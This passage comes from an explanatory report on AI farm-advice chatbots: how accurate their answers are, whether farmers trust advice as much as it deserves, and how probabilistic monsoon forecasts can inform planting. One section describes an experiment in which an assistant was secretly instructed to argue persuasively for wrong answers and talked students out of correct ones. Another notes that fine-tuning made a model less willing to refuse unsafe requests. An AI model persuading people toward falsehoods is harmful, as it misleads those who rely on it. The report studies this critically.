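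Whether lime is profitable also depends on the crop. In Rwanda, Jaleta and colleagues (2024) found that lime gave reliable returns on potatoes but was profitable on maize and beans only with a 50% subsidy.

Soil acidity reduces yields on 32.7 million hectares of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Silva, Aramburu-Merlos and colleagues (2025), in *Soil acidity remediation in sub-Saharan Africa requires targeted investments*. They estimate that lime would pay in the year of application on only 6.2 million of those hectares (19%), or 8.8 million (27%) when they count its effect in later years. These estimates come from models of soils, yields and prices, and cheaper lime would increase the area where it pays. For now, a message telling every farmer on acid soil to use lime would be correct about the soil but bad financial advice for most of them.

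Even advice based on a good local map can be wrong for a particular farm. *Targeting soil acidity investments at scale in Kenya* (2025), a report from the maize and wheat research centre CIMMYT, found that returns to lime vary substantially between farms in the same place. The East African text-message programmes had only soil tests for whole areas, yet according to Precision Development, some texts in one Kenyan trial gave a specific percentage by which lime would raise yields. Like the ministry's evidence on fertiliser, that figure was for yield, not profit.

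More soil tests would help, but researchers at UC Davis estimate that a test would have to cost less than 500 Kenyan shillings (about $3.80) before 90% of farmers would buy one. They also cite an earlier study from western Kenya in which a heavy application of lime increased yields fivefold and returned 95 times its cost. That result is hard to reconcile with Hijbeek's, so either the fields were very different or one of the estimates is badly off. In both cases, an adviser should not give all farmers the same number.

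### Advice that a farmer cannot carry out

Advice can be correct for the field and still be useless to the farmer. Pethe imagines a farmer who has armyworm but no money for the spray. Advice to apply lime has the same problem, because the average household in the UC Davis research was willing to pay less for a bag than shops charged.

Whether farmers can afford fertiliser depends partly on the time of year. In related work in Busia, Duflo and colleagues offered farmers fertiliser at full price with free delivery just after the harvest, when they had cash. The share of farmers using fertiliser rose by at least a third, about as much as when the price was halved. The same offer later in the season, when the maize needed the fertiliser, had no effect. So a text sent when the crop needs fertiliser may come too late for a farmer who has already spent her money.

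An adviser can often fit the advice to a farmer's budget. In Busia, a farmer could buy one kilogram of fertiliser for about 30 shillings, and the smaller dose was also the better investment. A chatbot would have to know her budget to suggest this. Collis and colleagues found in the AIEP project that the right answer often depends on such facts, including the previous crop, the fertiliser already on the field, and the inputs a farmer can find and afford.

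### Sound advice and a bad harvest

Suppose an adviser recommends fertiliser that pays in seven seasons out of ten, and this turns out to be one of the other three. The farmer has lost money, but the advice was not a mistake, because nobody could have known which season it would be. It is fairer to judge advice by what the adviser could have known at the time and by how it turns out over many seasons and farms. (An adviser who knew the odds and left them out of the message is open to a different criticism.)

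One bad harvest is weak evidence against the advice. In a made-up example, 80 of every 100 recommendations are sound and 20 are bad, and a poor harvest follows 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the bad ones. That gives 36 poor harvests, 24 after sound advice and 12 after bad advice, so after a poor harvest the advice is twice as likely to have been sound as bad. Likewise, a good harvest does not prove that the advice was good, and one season's profits cannot settle whether a forecast was useful.

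The Busia data show roughly how much noise a farmer faces. The average return in the half-teaspoon result was 36%, and the margin of error implies that the return on a single farm typically differed from that average by about 240 percentage points. Some of that difference was error in measuring tiny plots. For the 61 farmers who took part in two trials, the return in the earlier trial did not predict the return in the later one. Duflo and colleagues also found that in the bottom 13.5% of the range, fertilised plots earned less than unfertilised ones after the cost of the fertiliser. They could not tell whether this was because fertiliser did not suit those farms or because the season went badly.

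Comparisons between neighbouring plots under the same rain on 85 farms revealed the fault in the official package. A farmer who fertilises her whole field has no such comparison and sees only one result a season.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Researchers have tested chatbots' answers in several ways, and the results range from excellent to alarming.

The most favourable result comes from Collis and colleagues. Agronomists in Kenya and India prepared 114 questions in English with reference answers, drawing partly on the 28,896 questions that farmers had asked the AIEP chatbots. Agronomists then rated several language models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding and whether a farmer could act on them. All the models received very high ratings, with no significant difference between them. A language model acting as judge gave similar, sometimes slightly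 lower, ratings overall, but agreed only loosely with the agronomists on individual answers.

Singh and colleagues at Digital Green used a stricter method. They had experts write or correct answers to questions from farmers in Bihar, split each answer into separate facts (about nine on average), and measured how many of those facts a model's answer contained. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini covered 26% of them, or two or three per question. After fine-tuning (further training on the experts' facts), it covered 50%. In a blind comparison of 308 pairs of answers, four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned version 66% of the time.

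The two studies do not contradict each other, because an answer can be accurate and still leave out most of what an expert would include. About 64% of GPT-4o Mini's facts matched the experts' before fine-tuning and 53% afterwards, but the unmatched facts were not necessarily wrong, since an expert's answer can also leave out true facts.

The researchers checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for outright contradictions of the experts. Ordinary models contradicted them in 3.2% of cases. The rate was 1.4% for fine-tuned models combined with a second model that rewrote the facts as a conversational answer. That is about six contradictions against three, so the improvement may be due to chance. Every version gave doses of more than twice the recommended amount in at most two cases. Two cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 800 to one in 28, which is too wide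 a range for an operator to judge whether the service is safe.

The worst results are in Bengali. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested six models on about 350 questions about treatments, drawn from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh. An automatic check counted an answer as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the official source. The models got between 12% and 44% right from memory, and between 31% and 54% right when given the passage containing the answer.

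Some of the failures are less serious than they sound, because the check would reject even a suitable alternative product. But even when given the correct passage, the models named chemicals that the source did not support in 4% to 7% of answers. Reza and colleagues treat this as a best case, since a real service will sometimes retrieve the wrong passage. Two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, invented more chemicals with the passage than without it. They had rarely invented any from memory because they mostly gave noncommittal answers, and the passage led them to answer more often.

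| Test | Models | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collis and colleagues: 114 English questions | Several general models | Agronomists; a language model | Very high ratings, no significant differences |
| Singh and colleagues: 1,197 questions from Bihar | Ten general models | Comparison with experts' facts | 13% to 42% of the facts covered |
| Same questions | GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned | Same | 50% of the facts covered |
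| 200 pesticide questions from the same study | General models; fine-tuned models | Same | Contradictions in 3.2%; 1.4% |
| Reza and colleagues: about 350 Bengali treatment questions | Five general models, one fine-tuned | Exact match with official source | 12% to 44% correct from memory; 31% to 54% with the passage |

All of these tests used written questions, so they leave out errors in recognising farmers' speech. Collis and colleagues report that some speech-recognition software for Gikuyu writes the accent on "u" and "i" as a different mark, which can lead the translation software to produce a substantially different sentence. The new recogniser performed very well by itself, but much less well when combined with translation.

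None of the tests put the same questions to extension agents or input dealers, so they can't show whether a farmer would do better by asking a person. The tested models are also old by late-2026 standards, and a service that has upgraded probably makes fewer mistakes.

Researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln tested AI advice in the field by letting GPT-4o manage a plot in a farm-management competition for a whole season. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the plot's yield was in the top third, but that it used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not among the most profitable. Simple grain-selling decisions, which the AI did not make, held profit back. The researchers sometimes overruled the AI, and it struggled when it lacked live weather forecasts, irrigation costs or information on how the soil varied across the field. A small farmer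 in Embu has far less data to give an AI than the researchers did.

### Why one accuracy score hides harm

A 2% error rate would be tolerable for tips on when to plant beans but not for doses of a toxic pesticide, and a single score combines both kinds of error.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100,000 questions, of which 5,000 are about pesticide doses. The first is wrong 2% of the time on every subject. It makes 2,000 mistakes, including 100 wrong doses, and is 98% accurate. The second is wrong on 0.2% of dose questions and 3% of other questions. It makes 2,860 mistakes, including 10 wrong doses, and is about 97% accurate. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the first, which gives ten times as many wrong doses.

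Reza and colleagues trained their own model on farming answers, then repeated the training. Its score on treatment questions fell to zero, while its scores on other subjects barely changed. Training also made the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. An operator who tested only general farming knowledge would have missed both problems.

Singh and colleagues accept some loss of precision in return for fuller answers, because they consider a missing dose or safety precaution riskier than a slightly inaccurate recommendation. Reza and colleagues think wrong doses are more likely than omissions to cause harm in the field. Reza and colleagues have the better case on doses, because a farmer can spray a wrong dose straight away but has to ask someone or read the label if the answer gives none. Singh and colleagues are right about precautions, since a farmer can easily follow an answer that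 doesn't mention gloves.

The size of the error also matters. A dose that is 10% too high and one that is ten times too high each count as one mistake unless the tester separates them, as Singh and colleagues did.

### Reports of harm to farmers

The studies of farm chatbots give plenty of reasons to expect harm, but they contain no well-documented case of a farmer losing a crop or falling ill because of a chatbot's answer. The World Bank warns that wrong advice on pesticides, fertiliser or planting time could reduce yields, break the law or damage health, but gives no example. Collis and colleagues give real examples of misheard and mistranslated words, but do not report any resulting losses. Singh and colleagues and Reza and colleagues tested answers, but did not study what happened when farmers used them.

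The best-measured loss from farm advice in this section is therefore the one from Kenya's official fertiliser package, which involved no AI.

The lack of documented cases is not good evidence that chatbots are safe. A farmer whose crop fails after bad advice may blame the weather, and the services mostly publish counts of users and questions. Bharat-VISTAAR had handled over 7.2 million questions by July 2026. If 1% of them were about pesticide doses, and the chatbot got 1% of those wrong, it would have given about 720 wrong doses. Both percentages are invented to illustrate how many errors could go unreported.

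The World Bank says that most current services have an extension agent or agronomist check answers before they reach farmers. That may be true of services that work through agents, but when a caller hears an answer within eight seconds of asking, nobody can check it first.

Operators could look for harm directly by having agronomists search stored conversations for dangerous answers, then call the farmers who received them and ask what they did. 60 Decibels has shown that part of this is practical, since its interviewers in Kenya worked from each farmer's last three questions to FarmerChat.

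## Whether farmers trust the advice as much as it deserves

A farmer has calibrated trust in an adviser when she relies on it as much as its record justifies. She misses out on gains if she ignores advice that is usually right, and she bears the losses from its mistakes if she follows advice that is often wrong.

The best evidence on whether farmers trust advice as much as it deserves comes from weather forecasts in India, because farmers can see whether it rained. They seem to act on forecasts with a good record and ignore those without one, although a single false alarm can put some of them off a good service. Chatbot users rarely find out whether an answer was right. In recent experiments, people who got no such feedback were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

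### Reliance and accuracy

Take-up alone cannot show whether farmers trust an adviser too much. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the farmers in each of two villages follow 60. In one village, all 60 are right, so the farmers avoid every mistake but miss 20 good recommendations. In the other, 48 are right and 12 are wrong, which is what we would expect if the farmers picked at random. To tell the villages apart, a researcher needs to know which recommendations were right and which ones each village followed.

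Calibrated trust can mean following every recommendation from an adviser that is right only 80% of the time. This is the best a farmer can do if she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong and her own judgement is right half the time. If she followed four in five at random and used her own judgement for the rest, she would be right only 74% of the time. By the same logic, she should ignore an adviser that is less accurate than she is.

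Most surveys of farmers' trust don't measure whether the advice is correct. For example, 99% of Kenyan FarmerChat users surveyed called its recommendations trustworthy, but the survey did not check the recommendations themselves. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which extension officers check advice drafted by AI. The 36 farmers who answered its questionnaire strongly agreed that the check raised their trust. That added trust is warranted if the officers catch mistakes, but if they approve drafts without reading them, farmers trust the advice more even though it is no better.

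Farmers also trust advice for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) reports on a chatbot that explains soil sensor readings. Farmers came to trust it because its advice seemed precise and agreed with what they already thought, which can also be true of wrong advice.

Trusting advice more does not in itself lead to better results. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, those who trusted it more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Across all answers, the two effects cancelled out.

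### Monsoon forecasts with and without skill

In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) measured both how much farmers in India trust a rain forecast and how much trust it deserves. Around the end of June, when farmers are deciding how much to spend on preparing land and planting, the India Meteorological Department forecasts how far the rain from July to September will be above or below normal in each large region. This spending is far more profitable in a wet year.

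The researchers measured forecast skill as the correlation between the forecast and the rain that fell, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They had records for 477 farmers in six villages from 2005 to 2011. The correlation was 0.27 in the four Maharashtra villages, which is low but useful, and zero or negative in the two Andhra Pradesh villages. The Maharashtra farmers spent more on planting when the department forecast more rain, while the Andhra Pradesh farmers showed no significant response.

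Seven seasons are very few for estimating a correlation, and six villages can differ in many ways besides the quality of their forecasts. So Rosenzweig and Udry also looked at 2,219 farmers across India. Farmers responded more strongly to the forecast in areas where it had been better. Forecast skill mattered less to the responses of farmers with irrigation, who depend less on rain. Neither rice growing nor the variability of local rainfall explained the pattern. The researchers concede that some of the differences in skill between villages could be noise, but pure noise would be unlikely to correlate with farmers' responses.

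How strongly farmers respond is less clear. In the six villages, a forecast one percentage point higher raised spending on planting by 48%. In the national data, the increase was 9% for farmers without irrigation, even where the forecast was fairly skilful. The study also does not show how farmers learned which forecasts to follow. They may have remembered past years or listened to older neighbours.

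Using a skilful forecast raises average profits but makes them more variable. This finding comes from a simulation, in which the researchers followed a typical farmer in one Maharashtra village, Shirapur, through 20 seasons. If he spent the same 10,300 rupees on planting every year, he earned 42,300 rupees a season on average. If he adjusted his spending to the forecast, he earned 46,625 rupees, about 10% more. His worst season came when the forecast was good and the rain was poor, because he had spent more on a crop that then failed. (The paper also puts the gain from each extra 0.1 of correlation at 43,000 rupees. That is hard to believe when using the forecast at all is worth about 4,300.)

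The paper quotes a 2012 newspaper report of one such season. Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra, spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the department stood by its prediction of a normal monsoon, and then watched his fields dry out. He was furious with the weather office. He may still have been right to rely on the forecast, since a farmer who trusts forecasts exactly as much as they deserve will sometimes lose money this way.

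### Coffee farmers after a false alarm

In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied how a single wrong forecast affects trust among coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka, first in games and then in a real forecast service. Two of the three authors work for Precision Development, which runs the service with India's Coffee Board.

In 2023, 1,212 farmers played two games for small cash prizes. In one, they advised an imaginary vendor which of two villages to sell hot tea in, knowing that tea sells better in the rain. They saw a forecast for each village, such as a 60% chance of rain in one and 90% in the other, and staked one to five points on their choice. A computer then drew the weather using the stated probabilities, so a 90% forecast came true nine times in ten. In the other game, farmers decided whether to irrigate coffee or apply fertiliser, with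 and without a forecast. Farmers changed their decisions more when the forecast gave a higher chance of rain.

In the tea game, farmers overreacted slightly to failed forecasts. A failure was bad luck and gave no information about the quality of the next forecast, but in the next round farmers were about 3 percentage points less likely to choose the better village, which they otherwise did 87.5% of the time. They also staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less, from an average of 4.2.

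The real service began in 2024 and grew to more than 27,000 farmers. Every five days it phoned them with a recorded rain forecast for the next five days. Whether a forecast came true was largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could compare farmers whose last forecast had been wrong with those whose last forecast had been right.

After a false alarm, when the service predicted rain and none fell, the share of farmers who answered the next call fell by 9.2 percentage points from 60.6%, a 15% drop. When the researchers compared each farmer with her own behaviour at other times, the drop was 4.5 points, or about 7%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because it removes fixed differences between farmers. The drop was similar whether farmers heard the chance of rain or only the expected amount.

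Farmers may miss calls for reasons other than distrust. A dry week may send them out to the fields, for example, though the researchers adjusted for recent rainfall. Their phone survey of about 500 users gives some support for the distrust explanation. Among farmers whose last forecast had been right, 54% said they had recently relied on the service for a decision, and the share was 14.5 points lower after a false alarm. The share who said they trusted the service was only 3 points lower, which could be chance.

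Farmers with more to lose reacted more strongly. The drop was larger among those who grew arabica, which is more sensitive to weather than robusta, and among those without working irrigation. But farmers in areas where rainfall had varied most in recent decades reacted less strongly. The researchers think these farmers put up with more mistakes because forecasts are worth more to them.

Farmers reacted less to a later false alarm if the service's early forecasts had been accurate. A false alarm cut the share of calls they answered by 8.3 percentage points if their first five forecasts were all correct, and by 12.9 points if at least one was wrong.

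The team also tried explaining uncertainty to some farmers through an extra call every fortnight for two months. The calls explained that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten and that forecasts sometimes fail. These farmers reacted slightly less to errors, but they answered about 3% fewer forecast calls overall. By the study's estimates, the extra calls lowered engagement by 7.7 points among farmers whose forecasts had all been right, and won back at most 7.4 points among farmers whose forecasts had all been wrong. The extra calls therefore didn't raise engagement at any error rate, probably because farmers grew tired of being phoned. The same farmers also answered fewer of the ordinary advice calls.

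Before the service started, only about 35% of the farmers in the games trusted the forecasts they could already get, but almost all were willing to pay for the new service. They would pay 25.55 rupees ($0.30) a month on average, three times what the service would cost to run at full scale. A forecast can be worth paying for even if a farmer only partly trusts it, especially if she also watches the sky.

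### How much one mistake should count

Some of the coffee farmers' sensitivity to early errors is reasonable. Suppose a farmer at first thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good, and right 80% of the time, or poor, and right 50% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, she should weigh each possibility by how well it predicted what happened.

If the first forecast is wrong, the sum is as follows. A good adviser makes an error 20% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, so her belief that the adviser is good becomes

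(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 = 29%.

If the same error comes after three correct forecasts, the successes count as well:

(0.5 × 0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5³ × 0.5) = 0.0512 / 0.0825 = 62%.

| Record so far | Belief that the adviser is good | Chance that the next forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% |
| One error | 29% | 59% |
| Three successes | 80% | 74% |
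| Three successes, then one error | 62% | 69% |
| Eight successes in ten | 87% | 76% |

Suppose the farmer can predict the weather correctly 63% of the time by herself. If the adviser makes an early error, she should ignore it, but if the error follows three correct forecasts, she should keep listening. A good adviser gets its first forecast wrong one time in five, so even a farmer who reasons perfectly will sometimes stop trusting a good adviser. If she then stops answering its calls, she never hears the correct forecasts that would have changed her mind.

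In this calculation, three successes and one error give 62% in any order. Among the coffee farmers, the order did seem to matter, even after the researchers adjusted for how many correct forecasts each farmer had received. Either the farmers gave too much weight to their first impressions, or those who stopped listening missed the later successes.

Surendra and colleagues build the weight of first impressions into their own model. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each forecast:

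new trust = (1 − θ/t) × old trust + (θ/t) × a

Here *t* counts the forecasts so far, *a* is 1 if the latest was right and 0 if it was wrong, and θ sets how fast the farmer learns. The researchers set θ at 0.2 in their illustration. A farmer who starts with a trust of 0.50 drops to 0.40 if the first forecast fails. By the twentieth forecast, a failure can lower her trust by at most 0.01. An operator who wants farmers to stay would therefore benefit from launching in a season when the forecasts are most reliable, though a lucky start could also lead farmers to trust a poor service more than it deserves.

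### A forecast that comes once a year

The coffee farmers could see ten forecasts tested in 50 days. A forecast of the monsoon's start comes only once a year, so seeing ten of them tested would take ten years, and farmers have to rely largely on trust in the sender.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested one in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast about 40 days before the rains. To make it credible, the researchers delivered it with ICRISAT, an international crop research institute based in India. They divided 250 villages by lot, with about five farmers in each:

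- In 100 villages, farmers received the forecast, which said that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June.
- In 50 villages, farmers were eligible for index insurance, which pays out when a weather measurement crosses a set threshold, whatever has happened on the farm.
- In 100 villages, farmers received neither.

Before the forecast, the researchers asked all the farmers when they expected the monsoon to start, and the answers differed by up to four weeks. After the forecast, the dates farmers expected in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those in the comparison villages.

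The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that helped fund the trial, reports that farmers who had expected early rain cut their cultivated land by 22%, while those who had expected late rain increased it by 21%. Farmers who had already expected an average year changed nothing. In an average across all farmers, the opposite responses would largely have cancelled out, and the forecast would have seemed to have little effect.

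Farmers who had expected late rain raised their investment by 0.31 standard deviations on an index that combines land, crops and inputs. Those who had expected early rain cut theirs by 0.08 standard deviations, a change small enough to be chance, though the difference between the two groups is clear. Floods in July then made the effects on harvests and profits harder to measure. The value of food eaten per person was 7% higher across all the forecast villages.

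Farmers' response to insurance also depended on their beliefs. Those who expected early or average rain invested more when insured, but those who expected late rain did not, presumably because they saw little to gain from planting more, even with protection against a bad season. An accurate forecast might therefore make insurance more useful to farmers who are too pessimistic, but the trial did not test this because no village received both.

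J-PAL reports that the beliefs of farmers in the forecast villages were 27% closer to the forecast date than those in the comparison villages. If farmers blend their old belief with the forecast, as in the coffee study's model, they gave the forecast a weight of about 0.27. That weight may not be too low, even though the forecast would have been right in about 73% of past years, because the weight and the accuracy rate measure different things and caution is sensible in the first year of an unfamiliar forecast. The forecast turned out to be accurate, so the trial cannot show how farmers would have reacted to an error.

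Burlig and colleagues report that the forecast was accurate to within a week in each of the ten years before the trial. If its true accuracy is 73%, ten successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. An operator who advertised the ten good years and left out the longer record would encourage farmers to trust the forecast too much.

### When nobody sees the mistake

Farmers could check the forecasts from both Indian services against the weather. They usually can't check a chatbot's answer about a fertiliser or a pest in this way, and its wording gives little sign of how uncertain it is. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton business school, says in a Wharton Executive Education article (2026) that AI "carries few markers of doubt". A chatbot can state a wrong dose fluently, without the hesitation that would give a farmer reason to ask someone else if the advice came from a neighbour.

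*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers secretly told the model which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, it argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. The researchers told some students the correct answer after each conversation, but not others.

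The table gives the share of students whom the assistant talked out of their correct answer:

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. An earlier experiment used questions students were unsure about. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

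Trust can do harm even when it is well earned. These students had good reason to believe the assistant, yet it led 67% of them away from an answer they had known. Calibrating trust reduces the harm from bad advisers, but a good adviser's occasional mistakes can still mislead people.

Students' trust started high and fell when feedback showed that the assistant was wrong. Without feedback, it stayed high. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and come to trust the assistant if it had a good record. Students still followed the assistant that was always wrong, even though they rated it as mistaken more often than the one that was always right.

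These results probably overstate what would happen on a farm. The researchers instructed the model to be persuasive, which no farm service should do, and the students lost nothing by being wrong. Farmers also know a lot about their own fields, and knowledge helps people judge advice. In the students' first conversation, on questions they felt sure about, the assistant won them over 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. But on questions where they were unsure, which is when people mostly ask for advice, the assistant was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

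In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes secretly wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. So they could tell good answers from bad, but only slightly. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more.

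In a later experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for a correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues changed their behaviour with feedback alone.

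Access to a chatbot may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose the questions so that the AI model would almost always be wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, AI access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

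Letting participants win or lose 10 cents on each question helped a little. Those with AI asked it slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. A farmer stands to lose far more than 10 cents, which should make her more careful. For her, "I don't know" means waiting a few days, asking a neighbour or trying the product on one row first. But if a quick, confident answer leads her to skip those steps, she loses her main protection against bad advice.

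The film experiment does not measure how often a chatbot is wrong, because the researchers picked questions to make it fail. Three newer models all failed on the hardest of these questions but often got the others right.

### What farmers can find out for themselves

Whether farmers can learn how far to trust a chatbot depends on what they ask it, because the question affects how soon, if ever, they find out whether the advice was right.

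| Advice | When the farmer can check it | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain within five days | Within five days | Very little |
| The monsoon will start in mid-June | After about 40 days, once a year | Very little |
| Spray this product on this pest | Within days or weeks | The pest may have left by itself, or the farmer misjudged the dose |
| Use this much fertiliser | At harvest | Rain, seed, soil, pests |
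| Apply lime | After one or more harvests | All of these, and the previous crop |

In the cases near the bottom of the table, farmers learn very little from experience, as the erratic returns on fertiliser in Busia showed. A farmer could use the wrong dose for years without finding out.

When a chatbot covers many subjects, a farmer may judge its advice on one subject by how well it did on another. For example, a run of good weather forecasts from Bharat-VISTAAR could make her trust its pesticide doses, although these come from different sources and have a different record. A false weather alarm could also lead her to ignore correct advice on a dose. Nobody seems to have tested this with farmers, but it follows from the fact that they can judge only the answers they can check.

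The record of how accurate the advice has been can also go out of date. India's weather office changed its statistical methods several times between 1988 and 2011, so Rosenzweig and Udry did not use its full history to judge its skill. A chatbot operator can replace the language model overnight without telling anyone, and farmers then trust the new model because of the old one's record.

### Testing trust in farm chatbots

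Farmers' trust is one of the main outcomes in the Nigerian trial by Chamberlin and colleagues, which began in 2026 and runs until December 2027. All participating households can use an AI chatbot through the messaging app Telegram, but what comes with it is assigned at random. In 60 villages, the chatbot gives a fertiliser recommendation with a single estimate of the return. In the other 180, it also explains how much the return can vary. Some of those farmers watch a short video about risk, and others play a game in which they choose how much fertiliser to buy and then see what they earn.

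The game is the closest thing to the feedback that helped the students, but it teaches farmers how returns vary, not how often the chatbot is wrong. The trial compares ways of presenting advice without varying how accurate the advice is. If trust rises in some villages, the trial won't show whether farmers there trust the chatbot as much as it deserves.

Researchers could test this directly without deliberately giving farmers bad advice. The coffee researchers used errors caused by the weather, and chatbots make errors of their own. Agronomists who search stored conversations for harm could also grade a random sample of all answers, right and wrong, and interviewers who didn't know the grades could ask farmers what they had done. If farmers follow right and wrong answers equally often, they cannot tell them apart.

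Such a test would need a large sample. If 2% of answers are wrong, the agronomists would have to grade 5,000 to find 100 wrong ones. They would also have to warn a farmer as soon as they found a dangerous error, so the test would work only for decisions that farmers had already made.

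## Giving farmers probabilities instead of instructions

When early rain is expected to stop again, an adviser can tell farmers to wait before planting, or it can give them the probability of that and let them decide. Instructions are easier to follow, but whoever writes one has to choose an acceptable risk for everyone who receives it, without knowing who has a pump, savings or a job in town.

In 2025 the Indian government sent 38.8 million farmers forecasts of the probability that the monsoon would start in each of the coming weeks. The forecasts were better than anything farmers could have worked out from past years, but it isn't clear how much farmers gained from them. Probabilities can help a farmer choose when to plant, but not how much pesticide to use.

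### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for acting on a probability, called the cost-loss rule. Protect yourself when the chance of the bad event is higher than the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents:

p > C / L

Protection costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Going without it costs L if the event happens, which averages p × L, where p is the event's probability. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

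Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start, meaning that a dry spell will follow and kill the seedlings. A farmer can protect herself by waiting, but her crop then has a shorter season. Here are made-up figures for two farmers, in rupees:

| | Cost of waiting | Loss if she plants and the rain stops | Wait if the chance is above | Choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrigation or outside income | 2,000 | 10,000 (seed, labour, replanting) | 20% | Wait |
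| Has a pump | 2,000 | 4,000 (fuel to keep the crop alive) | 50% | Plant |

Both farmers are right. Planting now would cost the first an average of 3,000 rupees, which is more than she loses by waiting. It would cost the second only 1,200. (The rule slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because a farmer who waits loses nothing if the early rain does turn out to be false. Allowing for this lowers the thresholds to 17% and 33%, and the farmers still choose differently.)

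Outside income, like a pump, can reduce a family's losses when a planting goes wrong. A family with a wage coming in can buy new seed, while one without may have to borrow at high interest or sell an animal.

Any single instruction would be wrong for one of these two farmers. Telling both to wait would cost the farmer with the pump an average of 800 rupees, and telling both to plant would cost the other farmer 1,000.

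### Why a probability suits more farmers than a yes or no

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, turned this reasoning into a general framework. They also developed the forecasts that India sent out in 2025. Their argument starts from three assumptions:

- Each farmer's best choice depends on the weather and on circumstances that she knows and the forecaster doesn't.
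- The forecaster wants to help farmers but can send only a forecast, not personal advice.
- The probabilities are calibrated, so that events with a forecast chance of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

No farmer does worse, on average, with a probability than with a yes or no based on it. The proof adapts a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. A farmer who knows the probability can apply the forecaster's cutoff herself to get the same yes or no, so she can do anything she would have done with the simpler message. If her own cutoff is different, she can do better.

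The proof also requires farmers to understand the probability, which many may not. And Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's decisions don't affect another's earnings, which is false if a forecast leads so many farmers to plant the same crop that its price falls.

### Beating what farmers already know

A forecast can be better than a historical average and still be worse than what a farmer can tell from her own field. Aitken and colleagues give an example from a part of India around 18°N. Past records show a 9% chance that the rains will start there in the week after 26 June, but if they have not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%.

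The two figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years. If the rains have not started by then, only those years are still relevant, and 9% of all years is about 42% of them. Farmers can tell without the formula that late rains must still be coming.

Farmers who combine a forecast with their own knowledge benefit from any new information in it. Others rely on the forecast alone, perhaps because they assume the experts have already accounted for everything. Suppose hiring a tractor is worthwhile if the chance of rain next week is above 25%. A farmer who would have hired one based on her own knowledge might read "9%" and decide not to. The forecast would then leave her worse off, even though 9% correctly summarizes past years.

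Aitken and colleagues argue that forecasters should send a forecast only if it beats an "evolving-expectations" baseline, which updates the historical odds each week that the rains fail to arrive. The AI weather models they tested did not beat this baseline on their own more than a week ahead. Google's NeuralGCM, for example, was overconfident before the researchers corrected its probabilities.

### What one season cannot show

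Aitken and colleagues show that a single season is not enough to judge a forecast by whether the farmers who received it earned more, however many farmers take part.

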